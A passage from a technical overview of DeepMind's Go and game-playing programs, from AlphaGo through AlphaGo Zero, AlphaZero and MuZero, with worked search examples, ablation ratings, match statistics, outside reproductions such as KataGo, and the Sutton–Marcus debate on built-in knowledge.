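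The sum counts all visits to the position, and *c* was 5 in the match against Fan Hui. Like the bonus in UCT, the second term shrinks as the program tries a move more often. But it is also multiplied by *P*, so moves that strong amateurs would often play get a much larger bonus than moves they would almost never play. This concentrates the search on a few candidates per position without ruling out the others.

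When the descent reaches a position at the edge of the tree, called a leaf, AlphaGo judges it twice. The value network gives an estimate *v*, and the fast policy plays the game out to a result *z*. A mixing constant λ combines them:

$$V = (1-\lambda)\,v + \lambda z$$

With λ at 0.5, the value network's estimate and the rollout result count equally. The program updates the average value of each move on the path with *V*. When time runs out, it plays the move with the most visits, because a few outliers distort a visit count less than an average.

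This example is a toy position with Black to move and three candidate moves, after 100 simulations. The numbers are invented, but it uses the settings from the Fan Hui match.

| Move | Prior *P* | Visits *N* | Average *Q* | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 60 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.30 | 30 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.20 | 10 | −0.40 | 0.91 | 0.51 |

For B the bonus is 5 × 0.30 × √100 / 31, or 0.48. B has the highest total, so simulation 101 plays B. AlphaGo adds a new position to the tree only after more than 40 visits, and the position after B has had 30, so the descent stops there. The value network has already rated this position at 0.30 for Black, and the program reuses the stored number. The fast policy then plays the game to the end, and this time Black loses, so *z* is −1. The leaf's value is

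$$V = 0.5 \times 0.30 + 0.5 \times (-1) = -0.35$$

After this lost roll-out, B has 31 visits and its average drops from 0.15 to (30 × 0.15 − 0.35) / 31, about 0.13. The change is small, so the next simulation also goes to B. The search would turn to C only after five losses in a row, since C still has a large bonus because the program has hardly examined it. If the roll-outs go better and B passes 40 visits, the program adds the position after B to the tree, the policy network supplies priors for White's replies, and later simulations look a move deeper.

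In its matches, AlphaGo kept searching if the time set for a move ran out while one candidate had the most visits and another had the better average value.

### What happened when DeepMind removed parts

To measure how much each part of AlphaGo contributed, DeepMind ran a tournament between the full program and reduced versions, all on one machine with five seconds a move. The results are given as Elo ratings, where a 230-point lead means winning about 79% of games. In versions without the policy network, a simple pattern-based formula supplied the priors.

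| Policy network | Value network | Roll-outs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 2,890 |
| yes | no | yes | 2,416 |
| yes | yes | no | 2,177 |
| no | yes | yes | 2,077 |
| no | yes | no | 1,655 |
| yes, without search | no | no | 1,517 |
| no | no | yes | 1,457 |

On the same scale, the best commercial programs, Crazy Stone and Zen, rated 1,929 and 1,888, and Pachi rated 1,298. The full program won at least 95% of its games against each reduced version. Removing the policy network lowered its rating by 813 points, removing the roll-outs by 713, and removing the value network by 474. It is a little surprising that the value network mattered least, since it was the newest part. The roll-outs, the oldest idea in the program, mattered more even though the policy behind them was so weak. Silver and colleagues interpret this to mean that the two complement each other, because the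 value network approximates the outcomes of games between strong players, while the roll-outs exactly score games between weak ones.

The ratings are approximate. The version without a value network is rated 239 points higher than the version without roll-outs, so it should win about 80% of their games, but it won 61%.

AlphaGo played better when its priors came from the human-trained policy network than when they came from the self-play network, even though the self-play network was a much stronger player. Silver and colleagues suggested that people choose among a varied set of promising moves, which gives the search alternatives to compare, whereas self-play trains a network to settle on the single best move. The value network, however, was a better evaluator when trained on games played by the self-play network. They gave no figures for either comparison and did not test their explanation.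 Reinforcement learning therefore affected AlphaGo's match play only through the value network's training data, and the tournament did not separately measure how much it added there.

More hardware also made AlphaGo stronger, with diminishing returns. Going from one GPU to two raised its rating by 557 points, while going from four to eight raised it by 40. The distributed version, which used 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, had a rating of 3,140 and won 77% of its games against the single-machine version.

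### The matches

The single-machine version of AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. When it gave its opponents four handicap stones, it still won 77% of games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi. DeepMind then tested AlphaGo against human players.

| Opponent | Date | Conditions | Result for AlphaGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan Hui, formal games | 5–9 October 2015 | One hour each, then three 30-second periods | 5–0 |
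| Fan Hui, informal games | 5–9 October 2015 | Three 30-second periods only | 3–2 |
| Lee Sedol | 9–15 March 2016 | Two hours each, then three 60-second periods | 4–1 |
| Leading professionals | January 2017 | Online games | 60–0 |
| Ke Jie | 23–27 May 2017 | Three-game match | 3–0 |

Fan Hui was a 2-dan professional who had won the previous three European championships. He chose the time controls, a referee supervised, and both sides agreed in advance that only the formal games would decide the match. White received the usual 7.5 points for moving second. AlphaGo won 5–0, the first time a program had beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap. Fan lost the first formal game by 2.5 points and resigned the other four. He won two of the five faster games, but accounts of the 5–0 score usually omit them.

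Silver and colleagues concluded that AlphaGo played "at the level of the strongest human players", but the Fan Hui match could not support that claim. According to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* (2016), Fan was outside the world's top 300, and differences in ability near the top are very large. The paper's human ratings also depend on Fan, because DeepMind fixed its Elo scale to his rating of 2,908 and added his ten games to the tournament. AlphaGo's rating of 3,140 is therefore roughly what eight wins in ten against him would give. According to Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*, two specialists in computer games, Jonathan Schaeffer and David Fotland, still favoured Lee Sedol to beat AlphaGo after the result. Lee, who had studied the five published games, expected to win 5–0 or 4–1.

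Lee was a 9-dan professional with 18 international titles. He lost the first three games in Seoul, won the fourth and lost the fifth, and every game ended in a resignation. He played a later version of AlphaGo than the one described in *Nature*. DeepMind did not describe the changes until 2017, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues). The Seoul version had larger networks and ran on 48 of Google's own neural-network chips. DeepMind trained its value network on fast games that the full AlphaGo program, including search, played against itself, and repeated this cycle several times. The Seoul version had an Elo rating of 3,739 in DeepMind's internal tournament, compared with 3,144 for the version that beat Fan.

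Master, the 2017 version, differed more. It used a single network to choose moves and evaluate positions, and most of the training method that DeepMind published later that year for AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games. Master still started from human moves and kept the hand-designed inputs and the roll-outs. Its rating was 4,858 on four chips in one machine. It won 60 online games against the strongest professionals, and DeepMind (2017) also credited it with the victory over Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world. Gao (2017) gives the dates in seminar slides named after the paper they cover, *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*. These later ratings come largely from games between DeepMind's own programs, so they show that each version beat the last but are a weaker guide to how far each one surpassed human players.

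AlphaGo's margins of victory are also a poor measure of how close a game was. Its reward was +1 for any win, so it would choose a near-certain win by one point over a likely win by twenty. Commentators in Seoul several times mistook slack-looking moves that protected a lead for errors.

### Move 37 and move 78

Two moves from the Seoul match became famous. One was move 37 of the second game, which AlphaGo played on 10 March 2016. Playing Black, it put a stone on the fifth line, diagonally next to a white stone on the right side of the board. Michael Redmond, a 9-dan professional who was commentating, called the move creative and unique, and Lee took unusually long to answer. Google wrote in a post after the match that, based on its data, the move had a 1 in 10,000 chance "of being played by a human", and the same figure is associated with the other famous move.

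The 1 in 10,000 figure is an estimate of how likely a person would be to choose that move in that position. The post does not name its source, but the part of AlphaGo that produces such numbers is the policy network trained on human games. If the figure came from there, "a human" means something like a strong amateur playing on an online server, since the training data described in the *Nature* paper came from such games. Nobody could check the estimate by counting how often people chose the move, because the position had arisen only once. The figure does not measure how good the move was, or how likely AlphaGo was to win or to play it. DeepMind's later summary page, *AlphaGo*, shortens the phrase to a 1 in 10,000 chance "of being used", which could be misread as the chance that AlphaGo would play the move.

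The selection rule explains how the program could arrive at such a move. Suppose a move has a prior of 0.0001 and no visits, and *c* is 5. After 40,000 simulations, its bonus is 5 × 0.0001 × √40,000, or 0.1. If the favoured moves by then score below 0.1, which corresponds to about a 55% chance of winning, the search tries the neglected one. Whether it gets more visits then depends on the value network and the roll-outs. So the search chose move 37 even though the network trained to imitate people had given it a low prior. The move's effect on the result is less clear. DeepMind's page calls it pivotal, but An Younggil, an 8-dan professional who analysed the game, admired Lee's reply and thought the lead changed hands several times afterwards.

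In the fourth game, on 13 March, most commentators were giving up on Lee's position when he played move 78, wedging a white stone between black stones in the centre. Google put the chance of a human playing it at the same 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo answered poorly, while estimating its own chance of winning at about 70%. Its estimate fell sharply at move 87, and it then played a run of bad moves until about move 101. It resigned after Lee's move 180.

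AlphaGo uses the same priors to guess its opponent's replies as to choose its own moves, so a reply with a prior of 1 in 10,000 gets almost no search until the opponent plays it. The Go writer David Ormerod suspected a blind spot of this kind. This explanation is likely because it fits how the search works, but Google's post contains no analysis of the loss that would confirm it. If so, the narrowing that let AlphaGo search efficiently also left it exposed to a good move that people rarely play.

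### What a short public match can establish

Before October 2015, many experts thought that beating a professional at Go was impossible or a decade away. AlphaGo's match against Fan Hui refuted that prediction, since a single counterexample was enough. The results of a public match are also hard to manipulate, because the opponent wants to win, the rules are fixed beforehand, and the organisers cannot leave out the games that go badly. A laboratory's own tournaments give outsiders no such assurance.

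It is a poor instrument for measuring strength, because it has so few games. If two players are exactly equal, one of them has about a 19% chance of winning at least four games out of five. A 4–1 score is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true winning chance as low as 34%, so on the score alone Lee might have been the better player. The other results give these lower limits:

| Result | Chance if the players were equal | Lowest winning chance compatible with the result |
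|---|---|---|
| Fan Hui, formal, 5–0 | 3% | 55% |
| Lee Sedol, 4–1 | 19% | 34% |
| Ke Jie, 3–0 | 12.5% | 37% |
| Online professionals, 60–0 | practically zero | 95% |

These figures assume that the games were independent and the chance of winning was constant, which is a simplification because players adapt to an opponent they have already faced. Still, the 60 online games are by far the strongest statistical evidence that a version of AlphaGo had surpassed the best professionals, though they drew far less attention than the Seoul match. They were played by Master, a later version, so they don't show how strong the March 2016 program was.

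Match results could not show which part of AlphaGo was responsible for its success. That required a tournament between versions with parts removed, and DeepMind published one only for the 2015 version. Nor could a match show how the program would do against someone who had months to look for its weaknesses, or on any task besides Go. Google wrote in its post that the match "bodes well for AI's potential in solving other problems". That may have been a reasonable hope, but the evidence for it had to come from work on those problems. In the same post, Google conceded that a machine with the full flexibility of human thought was still a long way off.

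### How much of AlphaGo was new

Scientific American wrote in 2016 that AlphaGo contained no "genuinely novel insights or breakthroughs", only established methods, superb engineering and fairly standard hardware. This is close to right for the individual parts. Researchers had trained neural networks on expert Go moves since at least 2008. The policy gradient rule dates from 1992, and self-play is older than TD-Gammon. AlphaGo's selection rule is a variant of one that Christopher Rosin published in 2011. Programs for backgammon and Scrabble had already cut roll-outs short and used an evaluation function in place of the final result. In 2014, Maddison and colleagues combined a deep policy network with Monte Carlo tree search. Because the network was much slower than the search, they let the search continue while the network's outputs were being computed.

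AlphaGo had the first value network that could judge full-board Go positions well, which was made possible by a training set that took only one position from each game. Silver and colleagues also showed for the first time that policy gradient self-play could greatly improve a deep network that already imitated strong players. The scale was considerable for its time. Training took weeks on 50 graphics processors, one network learned from 30 million complete games, and the search ran on more than a thousand processors. In its match with Fan Hui, AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had, and it learned most of its judgement from games, whereas IBM's engineers had set Deep Blue's by hand.

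The ratings show roughly how much each part of AlphaGo contributed. Without its value network, AlphaGo was close to the 2014 design with better components. This version rated 2,416, already far above Crazy Stone, and won 98% of its games against that program. Adding the value network raised the rating to 2,890, and spreading the search over many machines raised it to 3,140. The 250 points from extra hardware are about half of what the value network added, though Scientific American called the hardware gain marginal. By these ratings, the single-machine version without the value network would have won about one game in eighteen against Fan Hui.

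## Removing human knowledge: AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaGo depended on human games, inputs designed for Go and the exact rules. Between 2017 and 2019, DeepMind removed these in turn. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, AlphaZero dropped most of the design specific to Go, and MuZero did not use the rules in its search. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, similarly describes the series as the removal of ingredients specific to Go. Each program still kept some human knowledge.

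| Program | What DeepMind took out | What stayed in |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Human games, hand-designed Go inputs, roll-outs | Rules, board symmetries, search settings tuned for Go, tree search, convolution |
| AlphaZero (2017, 2018) | Board symmetries, tuning for each game | Rules, the grid of the board, tree search, convolution |
| MuZero (2019, 2020) | The rules inside the search | Legal moves in the current position, final results, the grid, tree search, convolution |

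### AlphaGo Zero: a network that copies its own search

AlphaGo Zero uses one network where AlphaGo used several. The input is the current board position, the positions from the last few moves, and whose turn it is. The output is a probability for every move, **p**, and a number *v* between −1 and 1 that estimates the result for the player to move. The search works much like AlphaGo's, except that it evaluates new positions using *v* alone, without roll-outs.

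The main new idea was to use the search during training as well as in matches. Starting from random weights, the program repeats a loop:

1. It plays a game against itself. For every move it runs a search of 1,600 simulations with the current network, then picks a move at random in proportion to how often the search visited each one.
2. When the game ends, the rules decide the winner. The program stores every position together with the search's visit proportions, **π**, and the result, *z*, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not.
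3. It trains the network on these records, so that **p** moves closer to **π** and *v* moves closer to *z*.
4. It returns to the first step with the improved network.

The loop works because the search usually chooses better moves than the network alone. The network proposes moves by recognising patterns, while the search follows each proposal several moves deep and drops the ones that turn out badly. A network that copies the search therefore improves, and a better network makes the next search stronger. The search was still much stronger than the network after 40 days of training, when Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated the program at 5,185 Elo with search and 3,055 without. Thomas Anthony and colleagues had used a similar loop for the board game Hex the same year.

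The training minimises a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. The second, the cross-entropy, is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the search's proportions. The third penalises large weights θ to discourage the network from memorising its training games. The constant *c* sets the strength of this penalty.

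In a hypothetical position with three sensible moves, the network gives move A the highest probability, but the search finds a strong reply to A and uses most of its 1,600 simulations on move B.

| Move | Network's probability *p* | Visits | Training target *π* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 400 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.30 | 1,120 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.20 | 80 | 0.05 |

If the network's estimate *v* was 0.10 and the player to move went on to win, *z* is 1 and the squared error on the result is (1 − 0.10)², or 0.81. The cross-entropy is −(0.25 log 0.50 + 0.70 log 0.30 + 0.05 log 0.20), or about 1.10. One training step might move the probabilities to 0.49, 0.32 and 0.19 and the estimate to 0.11, which lowers the sum of the two terms from 1.91 to 1.85. The next search from a similar position will then start with a higher probability for B.

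This is a much richer signal than the policy gradient in AlphaGo's self-play, which scored every move by the result of the whole game. In AlphaGo Zero, each position has its own target, based on 1,600 simulations from that position. The final result still matters because it is the only information from outside the network. Without it, training could increasingly reinforce a wrong evaluation.

The search can also ignore a good move because the network gives it almost no probability. The program therefore mixes random noise into the probabilities at the current position, weighting the noise at 25% and the network's probabilities at 75%. A move with a probability of 0.0001 and a noise value of 0.04 ends up at about 0.01, a hundred times higher, so the search may try it. AlphaGo may have overlooked Lee Sedol's move 78 for this reason.

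### Human games against self-play

The first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games, with about 0.4 seconds of search per move. At 150 moves a game, playing them one after another would have taken more than nine years, so DeepMind must have run over a thousand at once. After 36 hours AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that beat Lee Sedol, which had trained for months. After 72 hours it played that version under the time controls of the Seoul match and won 100–0. AlphaGo Zero used 4 of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), and the older version used 48.

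The score is impressive, but it is weak evidence about the effect of removing human games, because the two programs differed in so many other ways. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues measured the effects of two of these differences by training four networks on the same set of self-play games. One was the switch from AlphaGo's plain convolutional layers to residual blocks, in which each group of layers adds a correction to its input. Residual blocks are easier to train when stacked deep, and using them added over 600 Elo points. Merging the policy and value networks added about another 600. Either change would also have greatly strengthened a program that learned from human games.

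For a more direct comparison, DeepMind trained a network of the same design to predict human moves in the KGS games and gave it the same kind of search. This program started out stronger than AlphaGo Zero and remained better at predicting professional moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. This is good evidence that imitation alone reaches a lower level of play than self-play. The human-trained network never played against itself, so the experiment does not show whether self-play would do worse starting from human games than from scratch.

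The closest test of how much human data mattered is AlphaGo Zero's match with Master, the 2017 version of AlphaGo, which was first trained on human games. DeepMind trained a larger AlphaGo Zero for the match, with 40 residual blocks instead of 20, over 40 days and 29 million games. It won 89–11. Master also used hand-designed inputs and roll-outs, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of the human games. The result shows that human data were not necessary, but it is weaker evidence that they were harmful, as the score is sometimes taken to mean.

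AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what players had worked out over centuries, including many standard corner sequences, and eventually favored some variations that professionals had not known. After three hours of training it chased captures like a beginner, and after 19 hours its play reflected the basics of territory and influence. It learned ladders surprisingly late, although human beginners learn them in their first lessons.

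### AlphaZero: the same program for chess, shogi and Go

AlphaGo Zero still depended on several features of Go. A Go position remains the same problem if the board is rotated or reflected, so AlphaGo Zero could turn each training position into eight. It also evaluated randomly rotated boards during the search, and DeepMind had tuned its search settings for Go. Chess has no such symmetry, since pawns only move forward and castling differs on the two sides. Some chess pieces also act across the whole board, which suits convolution less well, and games often end in a draw.

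Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, stopped using the board symmetries that AlphaGo Zero had relied on. They used the same search settings for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, except for the amount of noise, which depended on the typical number of legal moves. AlphaZero estimates the expected result, which takes draws into account, and continually updates a single network. AlphaGo Zero had replaced the network that played its games only when a new one won more than 55% of games against it.

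The team listed the knowledge that AlphaZero still used. The program is given the exact rules of the game, which its search uses to generate positions and score finished games. Its inputs and outputs follow the grid of the board. In chess, the inputs also record castling rights and repeated positions, and the outputs describe how pieces move. Replacing this description of moves with a plain list of all possible moves slowed training slightly but left the final strength almost the same.

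DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, using 5,000 TPUs to play and 64 newer ones to train. Each search had 800 simulations.

| Game | Training time | Self-play games | Opponent | Result over 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero (3-day version) | 60 wins, 40 losses |

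AlphaZero did not use the symmetries of the Go board, yet it beat AlphaGo Zero, which did, by a margin that two equal players would reach about 3% of the time. But AlphaZero trained on more than four times as many games. The symmetries had let AlphaGo Zero get more training data from each game, and DeepMind could make up for their loss by using more hardware to generate more games.

The chess result was also surprising because the best programs had used the same kind of search for 40 years, following far more lines than any neural network could evaluate, and earlier programs that used Monte Carlo tree search had been much weaker. Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second, while AlphaZero examined 80,000. Silver, Hubert and colleagues suggested that the older search combines badly with a neural network because it assumes best play by both sides, so a single badly overrated position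 can decide the move. Monte Carlo tree search averages many evaluations, so their errors tend to cancel. They did not test this explanation directly.

### The dispute over the Stockfish match

Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported that they had chosen settings to match tournament conditions. Many chess programmers disagreed, and the Chessprogramming wiki is among the places that cover the match. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's authors, told the website Chess.com that the score was not very meaningful, and gave these reasons:

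- Both programs had exactly one minute per move. Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into deciding when to think longer, and a fixed time made that useless.
- The version, Stockfish 8, was a year old.
- It ran on 64 threads, many more than its developers had tested properly.
- It had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions that it had already examined. At 70 million positions a second it would look at 4.2 billion in a minute, and a gigabyte has room for something like a hundred million.

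The hardware was also hard to compare. AlphaZero ran on four TPUs, chips that Stockfish could not use, and there was no agreement on what an equal machine would be. Stockfish also played without its usual opening book. DeepMind partly addressed this by playing another 100 games from each of the 12 most popular human openings. AlphaZero came out well ahead over these 1,200 games but lost 24 of them, which are not included in the headline score of no losses.

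The full paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play*, appeared in *Science* in December 2018 and resolved most of the objections. Each side had three hours plus 15 seconds a move, and Stockfish had 44 processor cores and 32 gigabytes of memory. Over 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155, drew 839 and lost 6. It also won matches against a newer Stockfish and one with a strong opening book, and it won when given a tenth of its opponent's time.

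The critics were right that the first match overstated the margin, since it implies a lead of about 100 Elo points and the second implies about 50. But any who expected fair conditions to reverse the result were wrong. On the question of built-in knowledge, the smaller lead is nearly as strong evidence as the larger one, because a program given only the rules had still beaten one built on decades of hand-tuned chess expertise.

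### MuZero: planning without the rules

AlphaZero can look ahead only because the rules of the game give it a perfect simulator. Atari games have rules too, but a player sees only the screen. The emulator could serve as a simulator, as it had for Bellemare and colleagues, but searching with it was slow. Most tasks outside games have no emulator.

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the simulator with a neural network. MuZero has three learned functions:

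$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad \mathbf{p}^k, v^k = f(s^k)$$

The representation function *h* turns what the program has observed so far, such as the last 32 screens, into a hidden state *s*⁰, a block of numbers. The dynamics function *g* takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function *f* takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a board position. The search starts from *s*⁰ and applies *g* wherever AlphaZero would apply the rules.

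Earlier programs with learned models usually tried to predict the next screen pixel by pixel, which wastes computation on scenery and leads to errors that build up over several steps. MuZero instead predicts the reward, the value and the move probabilities. During training it takes a stretch of real play, feeds the five actions it took through *g*, and makes these three predictions at each step. The loss adds up the errors over those steps, comparing the predicted reward with the real one, the value with the later result, and the move probabilities with the search's visit proportions. The hidden state does not have to resemble the screen and can leave out anything that does not help with these predictions.

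MuZero removed the rules of the game from three places in the search. It learns how each action changes the state of the game. It excludes illegal moves only in the current position. Deeper in the tree, the network has learned not to predict them because they never occur in the games it trains on. The search also receives no signal that a game is over, so it can continue past the end, where the network has learned to keep predicting the same result.

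MuZero still had some access to the rules. It played its training matches in the real game, which blocked illegal moves and determined the winner. Schrittwieser and colleagues also used their knowledge of the games to help the network. In chess, they gave it the last 100 positions instead of 8 so that it could predict draws that depend on how long the players have gone without a capture or a pawn move.

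### Why one method could handle Go and Atari

Go has two players and no reward until the end, when the result is +1 or −1. An Atari game has one player, gives frequent rewards of any size, and may last 30 minutes. Covering both required dropping the simulator and changing the search.

The first is that the search adds up rewards on the way. Suppose MuZero considers two actions in Ms. Pac-Man, expects 10 points from the first and none from the second, and values the resulting state at 50. With the discount of 0.997 that it uses for Atari, the sequence is worth

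$$10 + 0.997 \times 0 + 0.997^2 \times 50 \approx 59.7$$

A value of 59.7 would be far larger than the exploration bonus, which is scaled for values between 0 and 1. MuZero therefore rescales each value using the lowest and highest values in the current search tree. If these are 20 and 70, then 59.7 becomes (59.7 − 20) / (70 − 20), or 0.79. Programmers don't have to specify how many points a game offers. DQN had dealt with the same problem by clipping rewards.

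MuZero used the same method for the board games and Atari, but some settings differed. Each search had 800 simulations in the board games and 50 in Atari. Atari also needed extra layers to shrink the image, different error measures, and value targets calculated 10 steps ahead instead of at the end of the game. As before, each game had its own network.

In Go, MuZero became slightly stronger than AlphaZero, although its network was smaller, with 16 residual blocks against 20. It matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi. For each board game, MuZero used 1,000 TPUs for self-play and 16 for training. Training on each Atari game took 12 hours on 40 TPUs. Across 57 Atari games, MuZero's median human-normalised score was 2,041% and its mean was 4,999%, compared with 1,921% and 4,025% for R2D2, the best earlier program, which did not use a model of the game. MuZero scored higher than R2D2 in 42 of the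 games.

MuZero used 20 billion frames per game to reach these scores, a hundred times as many as DQN and equal to more than ten years of play at normal speed. A second version, MuZero Reanalyze, used 200 million frames per game. It searched stored games again with the newest network, which produced fresh training targets without new play. Its median score was 731%, against 431% for the best earlier program trained on the same amount of play.

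MuZero scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge and close to zero in Venture, while R2D2 scored about 2,000 in each. A model trained on the program's own play can't predict a reward the program has never found, so planning with it doesn't help find the first one. Go doesn't have this problem because every game ends with a winner.

The learned model was also more useful in Go than in Atari. In Go, MuZero kept improving as its thinking time rose from 0.1 to 10 seconds a move, and it played about as well as AlphaZero did with a perfect simulator. In Atari, the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations, and a program that played the network's first choice, with almost no search, still did well. Schrittwieser and colleagues think that the model is less accurate in Atari. Search made more difference during Atari training. When they kept the network for Ms. Pac-Man but replaced the search-based training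 with Q-learning, the program learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

### Reproductions outside DeepMind

DeepMind did not release these programs, so outsiders who wanted to play against them or check the training runs had to build their own. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering (2019)* traces a wave of such projects to AlphaGo Zero, and attributes the earlier lack of them to the difficulty of getting enough master-level games. That can't be the whole reason, since Clark and Storkey had trained a network on human games in Edinburgh before AlphaGo existed. But once programs no longer needed human games, the remaining obstacle was mostly computing power.

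At Facebook, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) reimplemented AlphaZero for Go in *ELF OpenGo*, using 2,000 graphics processors, and released the code and the trained network. Their program won all 20 of its games against top professionals. Leela Zero instead relied on volunteers who donated time on their own graphics cards (*Mobile Networks for Computer Go*, 2020), and its training went on for years.

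These projects confirmed the central claim. Groups with no access to DeepMind's code followed the published method from random play and reached a level beyond the best human players. They also saw the same oddities as DeepMind. Tian and colleagues found that their program learned ladders slowly and never fully mastered them, and that its strength against other versions kept fluctuating even after they lowered the learning rate. The trouble with ladders may be because a ladder can depend on a single stone at the far side of the board after dozens of forced moves, which takes exact calculation more than a sense of pattern.

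The projects also could not show whether AlphaZero needed so much computation. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) examined that question with KataGo, which was built at the trading firm Jane Street.

| Program | Hardware for self-play | Total |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (Go) | 5,000 TPUs for several days | About 41 TPU-years |
| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks | About 74 GPU-years |
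| KataGo | At most 28 GPUs for 19 days | About 1.4 GPU-years |

TPUs and GPUs are different chips, so only the last two rows are directly comparable. KataGo used about a fiftieth of ELF's computation and was stronger, winning between 239 and 254 games out of 400 in each of three matches. It was also an estimated ten times as efficient as Leela Zero, but that comparison is rougher because Leela Zero had bugs early on and used some training data from ELF.

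Wu then repeated the first two days of training, leaving out one improvement each time, and measured how much longer the program took to reach the same strength.

| Improvement | Training slows without it by | Specific to Go? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the final score and who owns each point | 1.65× | Yes |
| Layers that summarise the whole board | 1.60× | No |
| Go inputs, such as ladders, and endgame shortcuts | 1.55× | Yes |
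| Mixing long and short searches | 1.37× | No |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30× | No |
| Cleaning exploratory moves out of the targets | 1.25× | No |

Mixing long and short searches eases a conflict in AlphaZero's training. Each game yields only one result, however long the searches, so the value estimate benefits from many quick games, while the move probabilities benefit from long searches. KataGo searches deeply on a quarter of its moves, trains only on those, and plays the rest quickly. Predicting who owns each point also helps, because if a program loses by misjudging one corner, the ownership map shows where the mistake was, which the result alone does not.

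The six factors multiply to about 9, well short of 50, and nobody has fully explained the gap. Wu suspected that some improvements would have helped more in longer runs, and attributed part of the rest to engineering differences that a single researcher lacked the resources to reproduce.

According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), KataGo's later networks had over 15,000 GPU-days of training, about 30 times as much as the original run, but still lost to programs trained to exploit their weaknesses.

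### Sutton, Marcus and the question of built-in knowledge

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that 70 years of AI research, including work on chess and Go, showed that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In his account, researchers tend to assume a fixed amount of computing power, which makes building in human knowledge one of the few ways to do better. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and within a few years a simpler method that can use more of it overtakes the one built on human knowledge. He thought search and learning were the two methods that scaled best.

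A year earlier, the psychologist Gary Marcus had interpreted the same programs the opposite way. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (Marcus, 2018), he objected to DeepMind's statement that AlphaGo Zero started *tabula rasa*, as a blank slate. He treated intelligence as the product of built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing a problem, built-in knowledge, and experience. A blank slate would have almost nothing but experience, whereas AlphaGo Zero's team, which knew Go very well and included Fan Hui, had given it tree search, convolution, the symmetries of the board and the rules. Marcus saw the program as evidence of "the power of building in the right stuff to begin with". He pointed out that DQN had been closer to a blank slate, and guessed, without evidence, that DeepMind had tried it on Go and failed.

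Later programs contradicted some of Marcus's claims about built-in knowledge. AlphaZero stopped using board symmetries in both Go and chess, and more training games made up for whatever it lost. MuZero dropped the rules from its search. Marcus had expected a program for both Atari and board games to need more built-in machinery than either DQN or AlphaZero, but MuZero worked with about as much as AlphaZero. He had also complained that such programs were limited to one board size, but Wu later trained a single KataGo network on boards from 9 × 9 to 19 × 19.

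But AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero all kept tree search and convolution. The one experiment that took search out of training, on Ms. Pac-Man, made the program clearly worse, and none of the three DeepMind papers reports a Go program trained without tree search or convolution. Marcus's broader point, that these systems succeeded with a well-chosen structure in place before learning began, still stands. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a similar reply to Sutton in *A Better Lesson* (2019), arguing that people designed convolution because they knew that an object stays the same object when it moves across an image.

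Much of the disagreement between Marcus and Sutton is about what counts as knowledge. Marcus counts tree search as built-in structure, while Sutton counts it as a general method, which people may supply as long as they do not also supply the contents, such as which Go shapes are good. By Sutton's definition, AlphaZero is a nearly perfect example for his view, and Marcus's strongest evidence does not count against it. But a definition that accepts any method that turned out to be general is hard to refute. Tree search looks general compared with a table of Go shapes, but rather specialised when we consider the tasks Marcus had in mind, such as understanding a sentence, where there may be no clear set of moves to search.

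KataGo gives the best numbers for comparing Go knowledge with general improvements to the learning method. Its two Go-specific improvements together made training about 2.6 times faster. If the price of computing halves every two years, that advantage is worth less than three years of waiting, much as Sutton would predict. The four general improvements together made training about 3.6 times faster. They contain no Go expertise, but they came from a person thinking about what was holding the learning back, not from extra hardware. The Go programs support Sutton's argument about knowledge of the task. His essay is a weaker guide to how much human design of the learning method still matters, and in these experiments that design mattered a good deal at any given computing budget.

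## Controlled comparisons: what produced the Atari scores

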